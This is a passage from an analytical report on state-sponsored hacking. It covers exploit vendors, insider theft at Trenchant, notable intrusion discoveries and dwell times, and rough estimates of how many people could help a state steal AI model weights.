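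But i-Soon's breadth came from fairly ordinary work. Researchers who study China told DeSombre Bernsen that the government underpays its contractors and keeps its most sensitive operations in-house. The leak is good evidence of how Chinese police and intelligence offices buy routine hacking, but it reveals little about how the Ministry of State Security would go after a well-defended AI developer.

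### Which parts of an operation each firm sees

Western firms tend to be more specialised than i-Soon. Some supply exploits, some sell complete spyware systems, and some provide staff who help run operations. The table gives the usual position of each. Some entries are inferences from the firms' products and contracts, because few of the people involved can speak publicly.

| Part of the operation | Exploit supplier | Spyware vendor | Contractor inside an agency |
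|---|---|---|---|
| How the flaw works | In detail | In detail, unless it bought the exploit | Often hidden inside a tool |
| Who the target is | Rarely | Depends on the vendor | Yes, for assigned operations |
| Work inside the target's systems | No | Mostly automated, on phones | Yes |
| The stolen data | No | Usually no | Sometimes |
| Why officials approved the operation | No | No | Only as much as the job requires |

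Exploit suppliers know how much trouble a particular defence causes, which people elsewhere in the chain often don't, because suppliers have to repair their products whenever the target software changes. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, summarises a discussion among thirty experts at Dartmouth College in October 2025. A participant with more than 25 years in exploit development said that a single update from Apple often forces the whole industry to rework its tools. A supplier could probably say whether a new protection would delay an attacker by a week or a year, but might have no idea how an operator moves from an employee's laptop to the servers that hold model weights.

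Spyware vendors combine exploits, software that takes data from a victim's phone, and a control panel for the customer. NSO Group's Pegasus is the best-known example. These systems let a government with few hackers of its own spy on people who use up-to-date phones. The customer may learn very little about how the break-in works. WhatsApp sued NSO for using its service to infect phones, and in filings made public in November 2024, its lawyers argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press a button. NSO replied that only its customers operate the system and that its staff cannot see the intelligence those customers collect.

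How much a vendor can see seems to depend on how it builds the system. Paragon, an Israeli company that an American investment firm bought in 2024, said in 2025 that it had ended its contracts with Italy. It said it had offered the Italian government a way to check whether anyone had used its spyware against a particular journalist, and the government had declined. If so, Paragon could not look up the answer itself. Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware, had much wider access. In December 2025 Amnesty International published an analysis of leaked material, including a training video in which Intellexa staff connected remotely to a customer's live system and could see details of the customer's targets.

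Even the best-informed vendor learns mainly about phones. That matters to an AI developer because its employees' phones may hold login codes and private messages. But the vendor's software automates most of the hacking, so its engineers get little practice at spending months inside a company's network and deciding each day what is safe to touch.

The contractors who come closest to that experience work beside government staff. Participants at Dartmouth said some conduct operations themselves, under the agency's legal authority and with varying amounts of oversight. Officials normally still decide the operation's purpose and how it should proceed. Nightwing, a contractor with about 2,200 employees, advertises people and products for offensive operations, though DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus found most firms reluctant to say whether their staff carry out intrusions. Cyber Command budgeted $52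 million in 2025 for expert contractors to support a task force that gains rapid access to targets.

Such contractors are probably few on the military side, since GAO found hardly any in Cyber Command's mission teams. There is no equivalent count for the intelligence agencies. A company's total workforce, like a military command's, is a poor guide to how many such people it has.

Many employees at the big contractors once worked for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, and those who know how a real operation runs may have learned it there. Counting agencies and firms as separate pools of expertise is therefore risky, because the same person may work in both within a few years.

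### Peter Williams and the Trenchant exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, moved from government intelligence to an exploit firm and later sold his employer's work to a Russian broker. He worked for Australia's signals-intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Uren (2025). For part of that time he did defensive work, checking security products for use on classified networks. In 2016 he joined Linchpin Labs, which former Australian intelligence officers and Five Eyes exploit specialists had founded to supply Five Eyes agencies. The defence contractor now called L3Harris bought Linchpin and another Australian exploit firm, Azimuth Security, in 2018 and combined them as Trenchant. Williams became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

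By then he had been stealing from it for about two years. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he took eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a broker whose customers include the Russian government. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. According to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, the US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, the same day.

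The size of the loss is uncertain. The Department of Justice says Williams admitted costing his employer $35 million. That figure began as an estimate he gave the FBI, before he confessed, of what two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, but the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, according to journalist Kim Zetter's publication, Zero Day. The companies' figures are sealed. Williams's contracts with the broker promised him more than $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million.

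Williams was able to steal the code because Trenchant kept so much of its work in one place and he had access to all of it. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes the theft using court papers. Trenchant kept its exploits on a network with no internet connection. Williams had "super user" access to everything on that network, including its activity logs, and he carried the code out on a portable device. When the FBI warned the company that a foreign broker had some of its code, Williams oversaw the internal investigation.

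That investigation led Trenchant to dismiss one of its developers. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser, but he said he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. If that is right, Trenchant had limited which exploits its developers could access but had not applied the same limits to the manager above them. An AI company that limits its researchers' access to model weights could make the same mistake with its administrators.

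Williams kept selling after he discovered that a South Korean broker was reselling some of the code he had sold to Operation Zero. His lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew they would reach the Russian government. Prosecutors have never named the products the tools attacked.

Google's researchers found that Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits in five complete chains, had also spread, passing from a surveillance company's customer to state-linked spies and then to criminals, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*. No public evidence establishes that Williams sold it. Given how Coruna spread, far more people may be able to use a top-tier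 exploit than to write one.

Williams sold finished code, and his contracts suggest how much that differs from expertise. The broker agreed to pay $240,000 for the first tool, more once it had confirmed that the exploit worked, and more again if he supplied updates, for example after the software's maker fixed the flaw. Trenchant's engineers, or someone equally skilled at the broker, would have had to write those updates. Foreign states have sometimes hired former officials to get that kind of help, which a copied file can't provide. Without the people who made them, each of the eight tools Williams took might be worth little after the next software update.

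## How much do incident responders learn about state attackers?

Incident responders see what an operation leaves behind, usually because a victim has called them in, whereas exploit suppliers see its start. Responders copy disks and logs, look for software that doesn't belong, and build a timeline from whatever has survived. Platform defenders, the security teams at companies such as Microsoft and Google, do related work remotely. They can see attacks on many customers at once because those customers use their companies' products.

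In a good investigation, investigators can often tell which accounts the intruders used, which files they opened, what tools they left behind and what hours they worked. After many cases, they also learn to recognise a group by its habits.

Incident responders have more trouble working out what the intruders wanted. In late 2025 Cold Relic, a Russian group that US authorities link to the FSB, took over an administrator's account at an American organisation and downloaded its entire cloud drive and staff directories. An investigator who saw only that case could list what the group took but had to guess why. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations*, reports that the group used the data to help it break into a second organisation while posing as a trusted contact. Investigators linked the two incidents only in 2026, according to Google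 Threat Intelligence Group's *COLD RELIC* (2026).

Failed attempts are even harder to study. An attempt that raises no alarm looks like the background noise in every company's logs, and most companies soon delete those logs. Routes the attackers prepared but never needed may leave no trace in the victim's network.

### The teams that keep finding state operations

Victims of state hacking often learn about it from someone else. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), written for a congressional hearing when FireEye owned Mandiant, says that only a few government agencies and a handful of companies are in a position to notice such attacks first. Six private or academic teams account for much of what the public knows about state hacking, and each sees a different part of the world.

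| Team | What gives it a view | Where it sees little |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Mandiant and threat-intelligence group | Victims hire Mandiant to investigate; Google also sees attacks on its email, browser and phones | Victims who never call, and countries where few people use Google |
| Microsoft | Runs email, logins and Windows for much of the world's offices | Systems that send it no data |
| CrowdStrike | Its monitoring software runs on customers' computers, and it investigates intrusions | Routers and other devices that can't run the software |
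| Kaspersky's research team | Antivirus software on computers worldwide, especially in Russia and other non-Western countries | The United States, which banned sales of its software in 2024 |
| Volexity | Close monitoring of a small number of clients, including think tanks | Almost everyone else |
| Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto | Journalists and activists let it examine their phones | Company networks |

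These teams can be small. Kaspersky's has just over 35 researchers, though they can draw on data from a company with nearly 200,000 corporate clients. Mandiant's investigators do far more casework. The firm's annual review, *M-Trends 2026*, is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

The teams publish only part of what they see. Clients may insist on secrecy. American firms have seldom exposed American operations, while Kaspersky, a Russian company, has exposed several that outsiders attribute to the United States. Commercial firms also write mostly about the kinds of victim that can pay them. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) found that these firms' reports gave little space to attacks on activists and other civil-society groups. Deibert has an interest in this finding because he runs Citizen Lab, which works with those groups,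 but the finding fits the firms' incentives.

### Three discoveries and the clues behind them

The public learned of the SolarWinds operation because FireEye checked a phone registration. In late November 2020, a security alert at the company showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People do this whenever they buy a new phone, so staff could easily have ignored the alert. Instead, they asked the employee, who had not registered the phone.

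FireEye assigned more than 100 people to the investigation. They compared the traces with evidence from 17 years of investigations and soon suspected a foreign intelligence service. Mandia said the intruders went after particular people and information, as if they were following a collection list. But his staff didn't know how the intruders had got in. After exhausting almost every other lead, they took apart the SolarWinds software on one of their servers and found malicious code that had arrived in an official update. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published how to detect the code the next day. The earliest compromise it found dated from spring 2020, according to ASIS International, so the intruders had been inside for roughly six months before the alert.

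Two other organisations had already seen signs of the SolarWinds breach. Schneier, in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, quotes a Wired investigation that found the Department of Justice noticed strange traffic from a server running SolarWinds software in late May 2020 but didn't understand what it meant. Volexity had removed the same group from one think tank's network more than once. SecurityWeek reports that when the hackers returned in June and July 2020, Volexity's investigators suspected the SolarWinds server but couldn't establish exactly how the hackers had got in.

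All three had a clue, but only FireEye took the software apart, which Mandia said required very special skills. FireEye also had good monitoring and was searching its own network, so it didn't need a client's permission. Recorded Future quotes Senator Mark Warner as doubting that the United States would ever have learned the full story if FireEye had kept quiet.

Even then, CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, warned that the attackers probably had other ways in that nobody had found. It was investigating similar intrusions at organisations that didn't use the SolarWinds product. FireEye could not tell how the intruders planned to use the security-testing tools they had stolen from it.

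In the Microsoft case, a customer noticed the intrusion before the company did. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives an unusually full account because the board, a panel of US officials and private experts, could question the company and the agencies involved. On 15 June 2023, State Department staff noticed odd access to the department's email. The next day, they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The rule used a log of which emails someone had opened, which Microsoft gave only to customers who paid for a premium service. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft.

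Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or broken into devices. Ten days later it discovered that the intruders, a Chinese-linked group it calls Storm-0558, were forging login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. A flaw in Microsoft's systems made the key work on almost any account in its Exchange Online email service. The group had got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, in some cases for at least six weeks. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Most of the victims could not have discovered the breach themselves, because only Microsoft had the means to identify who was affected.

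Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including an insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the most probable source was a file saved when a system crashed. It later admitted to the board that it had found no such file containing the key. Microsoft also suspects a link to a 2021 break-in by the same group, but has no specific evidence. When the board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had stolen the key, or whether it had taken others.

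The case did give investigators a rare look at the group's fallback. Almost as soon as Microsoft blocked the key, the group began sending phishing emails to regain access to the same mailboxes. It may have chosen phishing because it was the quickest alternative, even if it had better ones. Accounts this detailed may become rarer, since the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

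Kaspersky found its best-known case in its own Moscow headquarters. In early 2023, its monitoring system picked up suspicious traffic from employees' iPhones on the office Wi-Fi. The company called the attack Operation Triangulation. The oldest traces dated from 2019, so the attackers had gone unnoticed for more than three years at a company whose business is finding hackers. The attack was still going on when Kaspersky (2023) first described it that June.

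Examining the phones was harder than noticing the traffic. The available forensic software couldn't copy the contents of recent iPhones, so the researchers searched backups instead. They looked first at message attachments, where Citizen Lab had found an iPhone exploit in 2021, but the attackers had deleted the evidence. The backups did show that a program Apple had retired years before was sending data, which gave the researchers a way to check other phones.

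Kaspersky's researchers still needed the exploit itself. In case the attackers were listening through the phones, they met in person and sometimes put the phones in bags that block radio signals. Their first attempt to intercept the malicious message failed, and Kaspersky says it still doesn't know why. It took the researchers several months to recover every stage of the attack, including four zero-days, and the attackers reinfected some of the phones during that time. Few victims could have done this, and even fewer would have been willing to leave the attackers in place long enough to try.

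Kaspersky did not say who was responsible. Russia's FSB accused the NSA on the day the company published, and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied.

In March 2026, Kaspersky (2026) reported that Coruna, the iPhone exploit kit that former L3Harris employees linked to Trenchant, was an updated version of the Triangulation code. Coruna has five exploits that attack the core of the iPhone's operating system. Kaspersky had caught one of them in 2023, and the developers wrote two more after Kaspersky exposed the operation. The other two may already have existed while the researchers were studying the infected phones. If so, months of expert work on real infections failed to reveal alternatives that the attackers had ready.

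### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's arrival and discovery. Across all of Mandiant's cases in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for espionage. Brickstorm, a tool that suspected Chinese spies hide on network equipment, stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Organisations noticed the first sign of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent.

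The espionage figure is the relevant one for theft of model weights, because the overall median also includes extortion gangs, which want their victims to notice them. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to intruders who hide for long periods on equipment with little monitoring. The statistics include those cases only because somebody eventually found them, so the rise may not be bad news.

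Investigators also lose evidence when an intruder stays longer than the victim keeps its logs. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. If an intruder arrived 400 days ago, the logs from the first 310 days are gone, including any record of how the intruder got in.

In Operation Highland, which the security firm Sygnia described in 2026, a Chinese-linked group called Velvet Ant spent nearly a decade inside an unnamed organisation. *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the organisation as a provider of critical infrastructure. The earliest traces date from 2016, according to SecurityBrief UK. The network had no direct connection to the internet, but the group reached it through servers that did.

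Velvet Ant altered the programs that check logins. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* reports that Sygnia found nine separately built versions of one altered component, which suggests that the group maintained it for years. The programs still worked normally for staff and produced no suspicious log entries, so a security team that waited for alerts had nothing to respond to. Sygnia does not explain how the group first got in.

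Dwell times also cover only the intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose a state breaks into nine networks on the same day. Defenders find five of the intrusions, after 10, 20, 60, 120 and 400 days, and never find the other four. The median for the five known cases is 60 days, but the median for all nine is 400, since four were shorter than that and four were longer. Mandiant's figure of 122 days is therefore best read as a low estimate, though nobody can correct it without knowing what share of intrusions go undiscovered.

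### Checking the guesses against leaks

Outsiders can also learn about state attackers from leaked internal files, which don't depend on a victim noticing an attack. The i-Soon files covered a Chinese contractor, and three earlier leaks covered American and British agencies.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large set of secret documents that let outsiders check their guesses about the scale and authorship of state hacking. That August the *Washington Post* reported from the documents that US intelligence services had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Researchers had publicly described only a few American operations from that period. Incident responders had already suspected that states kept access in reserve. The *Post* reported that in 2011 the NSA had hidden software on 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448, about one in eight.

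Regin, an elaborate spying program, is the best example of what responders can learn about authorship. Symantec and Kaspersky described it in 2014 without naming the state behind it. In January 2015 *Der Spiegel* published the code of a keystroke recorder from Snowden's files. Kaspersky compared that code with Regin and found that the recorder was one of Regin's components. The match confirmed the researchers' view that a state wrote Regin and gave them good evidence of which states had used it.

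The Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still unknown, began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. The year before, Kaspersky had reported on attackers it called the Equation Group and considered the most advanced it had seen. Kaspersky found that the leaked tools contained the same unusual encryption code that the Equation Group used. The Intercept then tied the tools to the NSA by matching a string of characters in one of them to an agency manual from Snowden's files.

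A later Shadow Brokers release showed more of what responders had missed. It included scripts that NSA operators ran on a target's machine to check whether other states' hackers had already broken in. In 2018 CrySyS Lab, a research group in Budapest, counted 45 sets of signatures in the scripts and could match only some of them to publicly known groups. In 2019 Kaspersky identified the group behind set 27, which it called DarkUniverse and which had operated from at least 2009 to 2017. The scripts date from about 2013, so the NSA could recognise this group about six years before any private firm described it.

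Symantec began following a group it called Longhorn in 2014 and found its tools on 40 targets in 16 countries. Symantec inferred from the group's working hours, language and choice of victims that Longhorn was a well-funded intelligence organisation in North America. That inference could be checked from March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing a set of CIA files called Vault 7. The development dates in the files closely matched the changes Symantec had seen in Longhorn's tools.

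Vault 7 also showed that attackers read what responders write. After Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group, CIA staff discussed what the group had done wrong and how to avoid the same mistakes. A published report may describe habits that the best attackers have already dropped. The CIA did not detect the theft of its files, and an internal review in 2017 concluded that the agency might still not have known about it if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them.

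The leaks mostly cover two allied countries, and the newest of the three stops in about 2016. The documents are also the agencies' own internal accounts, which may make their programmes look better than they were. But they generally supported the responders' judgements about who was behind the operations they had found. They also suggested that responders had missed a good deal of other activity.

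### Operations that nobody caught

Incident responders study the operations that defenders caught, so a careless team appears in their files more often than a careful one of the same size. An operation that never makes a mistake doesn't appear at all. Someone who learned about state attackers only from these cases would tend to think they are noisier and easier to stop than they really are.

New discoveries keep showing that the record of state attackers is incomplete. In June 2026, Google named a little-known Chinese-linked group that had spent more than a year stealing data from American and Canadian research institutions (The Straits Times, *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, 2026). In November, *Chinese APT uses SS7, Diameter attacks to spy on targets* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported another Chinese group that had been spying through Asian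 telephone companies since early 2025.

Tests give a clearer measure of what defenders miss, because the testers know exactly what they did. CISA's red teams gained deep access to two critical infrastructure organisations, and one of the organisations detected nothing, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to give a detection rate, but these testers had far fewer resources than a top-tier state.

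Responders can still build a fair picture of a group over time, because the same groups come back. Researchers have tracked Storm-0558 for more than 20 years, and Google linked it to the 2009 break-in at Google and the 2011 theft of login secrets from the security firm RSA. Even a very good group will sometimes be unlucky over hundreds of operations, and responders can combine what they learn each time.

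Access to many networks helps even more. Once one victim finds a clue, a large firm can search for it in the other networks it can access and find intrusions that nobody had noticed. FireEye's discovery exposed dozens of other victims this way. When Google released a tool for finding Brickstorm in September 2025, Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, told reporters he had no doubt that organisations would use it to find both current and past intrusions, according to CyberScoop. Cases found this way are less biased towards careless attackers, because they include intrusions that the victims had missed.

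This reply works best for groups that attack many targets with the same tools. It is much weaker when a state builds an operation for one target with new tools and servers, because clues from other attacks may not match anything there. RAND's top-tier attacker has the time and money to work that way. Theft of model weights is also easy to miss, because the thief copies the file and the developer still has the original. If a government then runs the stolen model in secret, nobody has a reason to start looking.

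## How many people have this expertise?

Nobody has published a count of the people who have broken into well-defended networks for a state. The published estimates mostly rest on one person's judgement or a few interviews, and they cover different groups of people. The most quoted one is American and sixteen years old.

### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

*A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, a 2010 report by a commission of the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a speaker who said that about 1,000 people in the United States had the "specialized security skills to operate effectively in cyberspace" and that the country needed 10,000 to 30,000. CSIS's online summary doesn't name the speaker. In *H4CKER5 WANTED*, a 2014 RAND study of the cybersecurity job market, Libicki, Senty and Pollak write that Jim Gosler "opined" this.

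Gosler was well placed to guess. He was the founding director of the CIA's Clandestine Information Technology Office, and Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Expert Shortage Puts U.S. At Risk* listed him in 2010 as a fellow at Sandia National Laboratories and a visiting scientist at the NSA. According to his official biography from STIB (2026), a Pentagon advisory board, the CIA office combined targeting, analysis, technology development, technical operations and human operations. Those functions cover most of the jobs in the hypothetical theft of model weights, so Gosler had probably seen more complete operations than almost anyone else who has offered a number. But no account of his estimate explains how he reached it, and a figure as round as 1,000 is best read as an order of magnitude.

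Gosler may not have been counting attackers. *Cyberwarrior Shortage Threatens U.S. Security*, an NPR story published by KPBS in July 2010, describes his 1,000 as the Americans able to do "the most demanding cyberdefense tasks" and puts the need at 20,000 to 30,000. Gosler said that flaws can lie in a technology's fundamentals, in its implementation, or in the applications built on top, and that working at that level takes a very skilled person. State attackers need that skill too, but people can have it without ever entering a foreign network.

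The figure began to sound firmer as others repeated it. Urgent Communications' *Wanted* traces the quotation to the NPR interview, although Dark Reading reported in 2010 that Gosler had made the estimate earlier. *Wanted* also describes the quotation's use as a "call to arms" for government, universities and industry. CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap*, from 2019, presents the 1,000 as something "interviews indicated", which makes one man's opinion sound like a research finding. By then the figure referred to people who could design secure systems, write safe code and build security tools.

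Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gave similar numbers. He told NPR that employers were all competing for "the same thousand people", who moved between the NSA, the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and Boeing. A year later, in T+D's *Training on the Cyber Security Frontlines* (2011), he estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 people had the necessary skills and that more than 30,000 were needed. By 2014, according to Libicki and colleagues, he was comparing most security staff to frequent fliers and the best to pilots. He thought the country had no more than 1,000 of the best and needed 10,000, but admitted there was little evidence that employers would hire that many.

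Paller's estimate of how many experts were needed fell by about two thirds in three years, while his estimate of how many existed barely changed, even though universities were training more people. He may have been repeating Gosler's number, so his agreement adds little support. Both men's estimates of a thousand are unrelated to the 1,000 people in RAND's definition of a top-tier operation, which describes the size of an effort.

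Estimates of need from this period don't help count attackers either. Nextgov's *Dire Need for Skilled Cyber Pros* (2011) put the government's shortfall at about 10,000 operators and testers, 9,000 more experienced "hunters" and 1,000 academic researchers. The operators and testers included people who worked on network defence, penetration testing and intrusion detection. It gave no separate figure for people who break into foreign networks.

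### Estimates from interviews

Libicki and colleagues interviewed people at five government organisations, five educational institutions, two security companies and a defence firm, as well as one outside expert. They concluded that the shortage was mainly in roughly the top 1 to 5 percent of the workforce, the people who can detect a skilled, persistent intruder or find the hidden flaws that let one in.

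The people Libicki and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how rare top-tier experts were. An official at a large government employer with 600 cybersecurity staff identified four as upper tier, and thought that number could at most triple, even under ideal conditions. Inside an intelligence agency, the share was closer to 10 percent. The agency may have had much better staff or set a lower bar. Libicki and colleagues found no clear line between the top tier and everyone else. Pay can't be used to draw one, because many of the highest earners combined technical skill with management.

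Converting a percentage into a headcount also requires a reliable total. NCSES, the statistics agency of the US National Science Foundation, estimates the American cybersecurity workforce at 164,000 to 3,492,000 people, depending on the definition. One percent of the lower figure is 1,640, and 5 percent of the higher one is about 175,000. Even a single employer can produce very different totals. For 2009, the Defense Department directly counted about 18,000 people in defensive operations and information assurance, but gave a figure of 46,000, including contractors, for a legal compliance report.

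DeSombre Bernsen (2025) provides the only worldwide estimate of how many people have a specifically offensive skill. She estimates that thousands of people can find zero-days and write exploits for them, with "numbers in the low hundreds that can be trained to do so well". She attributes this to multiple experts, and her footnote cites three anonymous interviews, with the founder of a vulnerability research company, an independent researcher and a former US intelligence official. If all three know the Western market best, they may know little about how many Chinese or Russian researchers to include.

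Her wording is loose too. Read literally, it means that a few hundred people have the potential to do this work well, and some of them may not have had the training yet. Most readers will take it to mean that a few hundred are already very good at it. She also doesn't define "well". The estimate covers only exploit work, not the operators who use the exploits or the analysts who choose where to use them.

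*How Alumni Engagement Can Help America's Cyber Agencies Address Talent Gaps*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts the number of NSA, Cyber Command and CISA alumni who have not retired at more than 10,000, without explaining how it reached that figure. The total includes mathematicians, intelligence analysts and people who only ever defended civilian networks, so the number whose job was breaking into networks must be far smaller.

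| Estimate | Who made it | Evidence | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | Gosler, by 2010 | His own judgement | Americans with the most demanding security skills |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | Paller, 2011 | None given | Americans able to deal with real attacks |
| No more than 1,000 | Paller, by 2014 | None given | The "pilots" of American cybersecurity |
| Top 1 to 5 percent | Libicki and colleagues, 2014 | Interviews at 13 organisations and with one outside expert | US security staff who find skilled intruders or hidden flaws |
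| 4 out of 600 | Official at a large US government employer, 2014 | The official's judgement | Upper-tier staff at that employer |
| About 10 percent | A US intelligence agency, 2014 | Interview | Upper-tier staff at that agency |
| Thousands, with low hundreds who are or could be very good | DeSombre Bernsen, 2025 | Three anonymous interviews | People worldwide who find zero-days and write exploits |
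| More than 10,000 | The Cipher Brief | The article's own estimate | Former staff of three US agencies, in any job |

### Who falls inside each number

These estimates can't be averaged because they count different groups of people. For example, a Frenchwoman who writes browser exploits for a private firm would be counted in DeSombre Bernsen's total but in none of the American ones. A former NSA operator who now defends a bank in New York would be among The Cipher Brief's 10,000 and might be one of Gosler's 1,000, but would no longer be in any agency's headcount. A serving GCHQ operator who has spent ten years working inside foreign networks, but always with exploits that colleagues wrote, wouldn't be counted in any of the estimates.

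The GCHQ operator has the most hands-on experience of the three. The published figures all measure things that overlap with experience of state intrusion, such as general security skill, exploit writing or past employment. Gosler's 1,000 could include anywhere from a few dozen to hundreds of people who have worked on state intrusions.

### A worked calculation

Another approach is to start with a force of known size and estimate what share of its people have the relevant experience. The calculation below does this, but most of its inputs are assumptions. Here, a hard target means a network whose owner expects a capable state attacker and has the staff and money to watch for one.

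| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the force | 6,000 | 6,000 | Assumption, somewhat above the size of the US Cyber Mission Force |
| Share in hands-on offensive roles | 10% | 30% | Assumption, guided by the mix of US teams |
| Share of those with experience against hard targets | 10% | 30% | Assumption, with no public data |
| Multiplier for former staff | 1 | 3 | Assumption about how long skills last |
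| People with the experience | 60 | 1,620 | 6,000 multiplied by the three inputs above |

At the low end, 10 percent of 6,000 is 600 people in hands-on roles, and 10 percent of those is 60. At the high end, 30 percent of 6,000 is 1,800 people, 30 percent of those is 540, and a multiplier of 3 brings the total to 1,620. Using 20 percent for both shares and a multiplier of 2 gives a middle estimate of 480.

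The force of 6,000 is a little larger than the Cyber Mission Force's teams, in which GAO found about 5,200 people, including contractors. About half of those people probably work in teams that could take part in an intrusion, but many of them are analysts and planners, so the hands-on share of the force seems unlikely to exceed 30 percent. A Cyber Command official told Breaking Defense that the original mix of operators, exploitation analysts and tool developers was a "best guess", and that the command might need fewer operators.

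The multiplier depends on how long people stay and how long their knowledge remains useful. If the force keeps a steady size, the multiplier can be found by dividing the years that skills last after someone leaves by the years that person spent working at that level, then adding one. If people work against hard targets for four years and stay current for another four, the multiplier is 2. It rises to 3 if their skills last eight years after they leave, and stays close to 1 if their skills fade almost at once.

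Each uncertain input can triple the estimate, but the share with experience against hard targets matters most because it has the least evidence behind it and could easily lie outside the assumed range. With the other inputs at their middle values, a share of 2 percent would cut the estimate from 480 to 48, and a share of 60 percent would raise it to 1,440.

The shares that Libicki and colleagues collected provide a rough check on this estimate. In a force of 6,000, four in 600 would mean 40 people, and 10 percent would mean 600. The calculation here gives 60 to 540 before adding former staff. The close match is partly luck, because Libicki and colleagues' upper tier includes defenders and managers, but it suggests that the assumed shares are at least in line with what employers have said.

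The calculation leaves out the NSA's own hackers. Matthew Aid put them at about 600 in 2013, all in hands-on roles, so only the last two inputs apply. Including them adds between 60 and 540 people, which raises the American range to between 120 and 2,160. Some of the military hackers he counted may since have become part of the Cyber Mission Force and so may be counted twice. But the NSA probably sends a larger share of its operators against hard targets than the military does.

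The Pentagon could narrow the range considerably with numbers it already has. A count of the people in each job graded as masters under its new pay scheme would largely replace the two percentage assumptions, provided that reaching that grade requires work on real operations and not just a test. A survey asking former staff when they last worked on an operation would improve the multiplier, and neither the count nor the survey would require naming a target.

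Outsiders could estimate the number with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one recruiter lists 100 people known to have this experience, a second lists 80, and 20 names appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the total is about 100 times 80 divided by 20, or 400. In practice, both recruiters would probably know the same well-connected people, which would make the estimate too low. Many of these people also can't confirm what they did. Still, the estimate would have a method behind it, unlike Gosler's and Paller's figures.

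### Why the pool may be larger

Gosler made his estimate before the United States built the Cyber Mission Force. Since then, the armed services have trained thousands of people, and many have left for private-sector jobs. If there really were 1,000 Americans with top skills in 2010, there are very likely more now.

Many people are also interested in hacking. DeSombre Bernsen cites about 600,000 users in 2020 on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to report flaws, and more than 200,000 on its rival Bugcrowd. The main website for tracking hacking contests listed 16,774 American teams in August 2024. Most of these people will never find a serious flaw in a modern phone, and the platforms have a commercial reason to quote big numbers. Pwn2Own is better evidence because its contestants hack real products. The teams at its 2024 contest in Ireland came from ten countries, so the skill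 is at least widely spread. But contestants don't have to stay hidden in a company's network for a year, so contests are weak evidence of how many people could.

China is the strongest reason to suspect that Western estimates are too low. DeSombre Bernsen reports that China's military universities and leading engineering schools teach applied hacking, and that some encourage students to break into American companies for their final projects. The state has hosted hundreds of hacking contests, and its agencies and contractors recruit from them. Paller told NPR in 2010 that the winner of one Chinese military contest was found inside the Pentagon's systems later that year. A service that tolerates being caught can let beginners practise on real networks, so they may gain hands-on experience much sooner than Americans who spend up to three years in training.

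Some of that practice is against easier targets, though, and China has its own shortages. BENS's *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap* gives a projection that the country could be short of 3.27 million cybersecurity workers by 2027. This figure covers ordinary security jobs, so it is almost no help in judging the top of the profession. But it does mean Chinese intelligence services compete with many other employers for the same graduates.

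Many of the people who describe the pool as small stand to gain from scarcity. Paller's institute sold training. The founder DeSombre Bernsen interviewed ran a business in a market where rare skills command high prices. Libicki and colleagues raise the possibility that government funding had created a "cyber educational-industrial complex" whose members instinctively argue for more graduates. NSA officials told them that fewer than 1 percent of positions at the agency, the largest employer in the field, stayed empty for long.

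The NSA had a low vacancy rate because it was willing to train experts instead of hiring them. Most of its new staff were entry-level graduates, some of whom then trained for up to three years. The low rate therefore doesn't prove that top experts were plentiful. Libicki and colleagues had no obvious stake in a shortage and doubted much of the alarm about one, but they found that the best people were hard to get.

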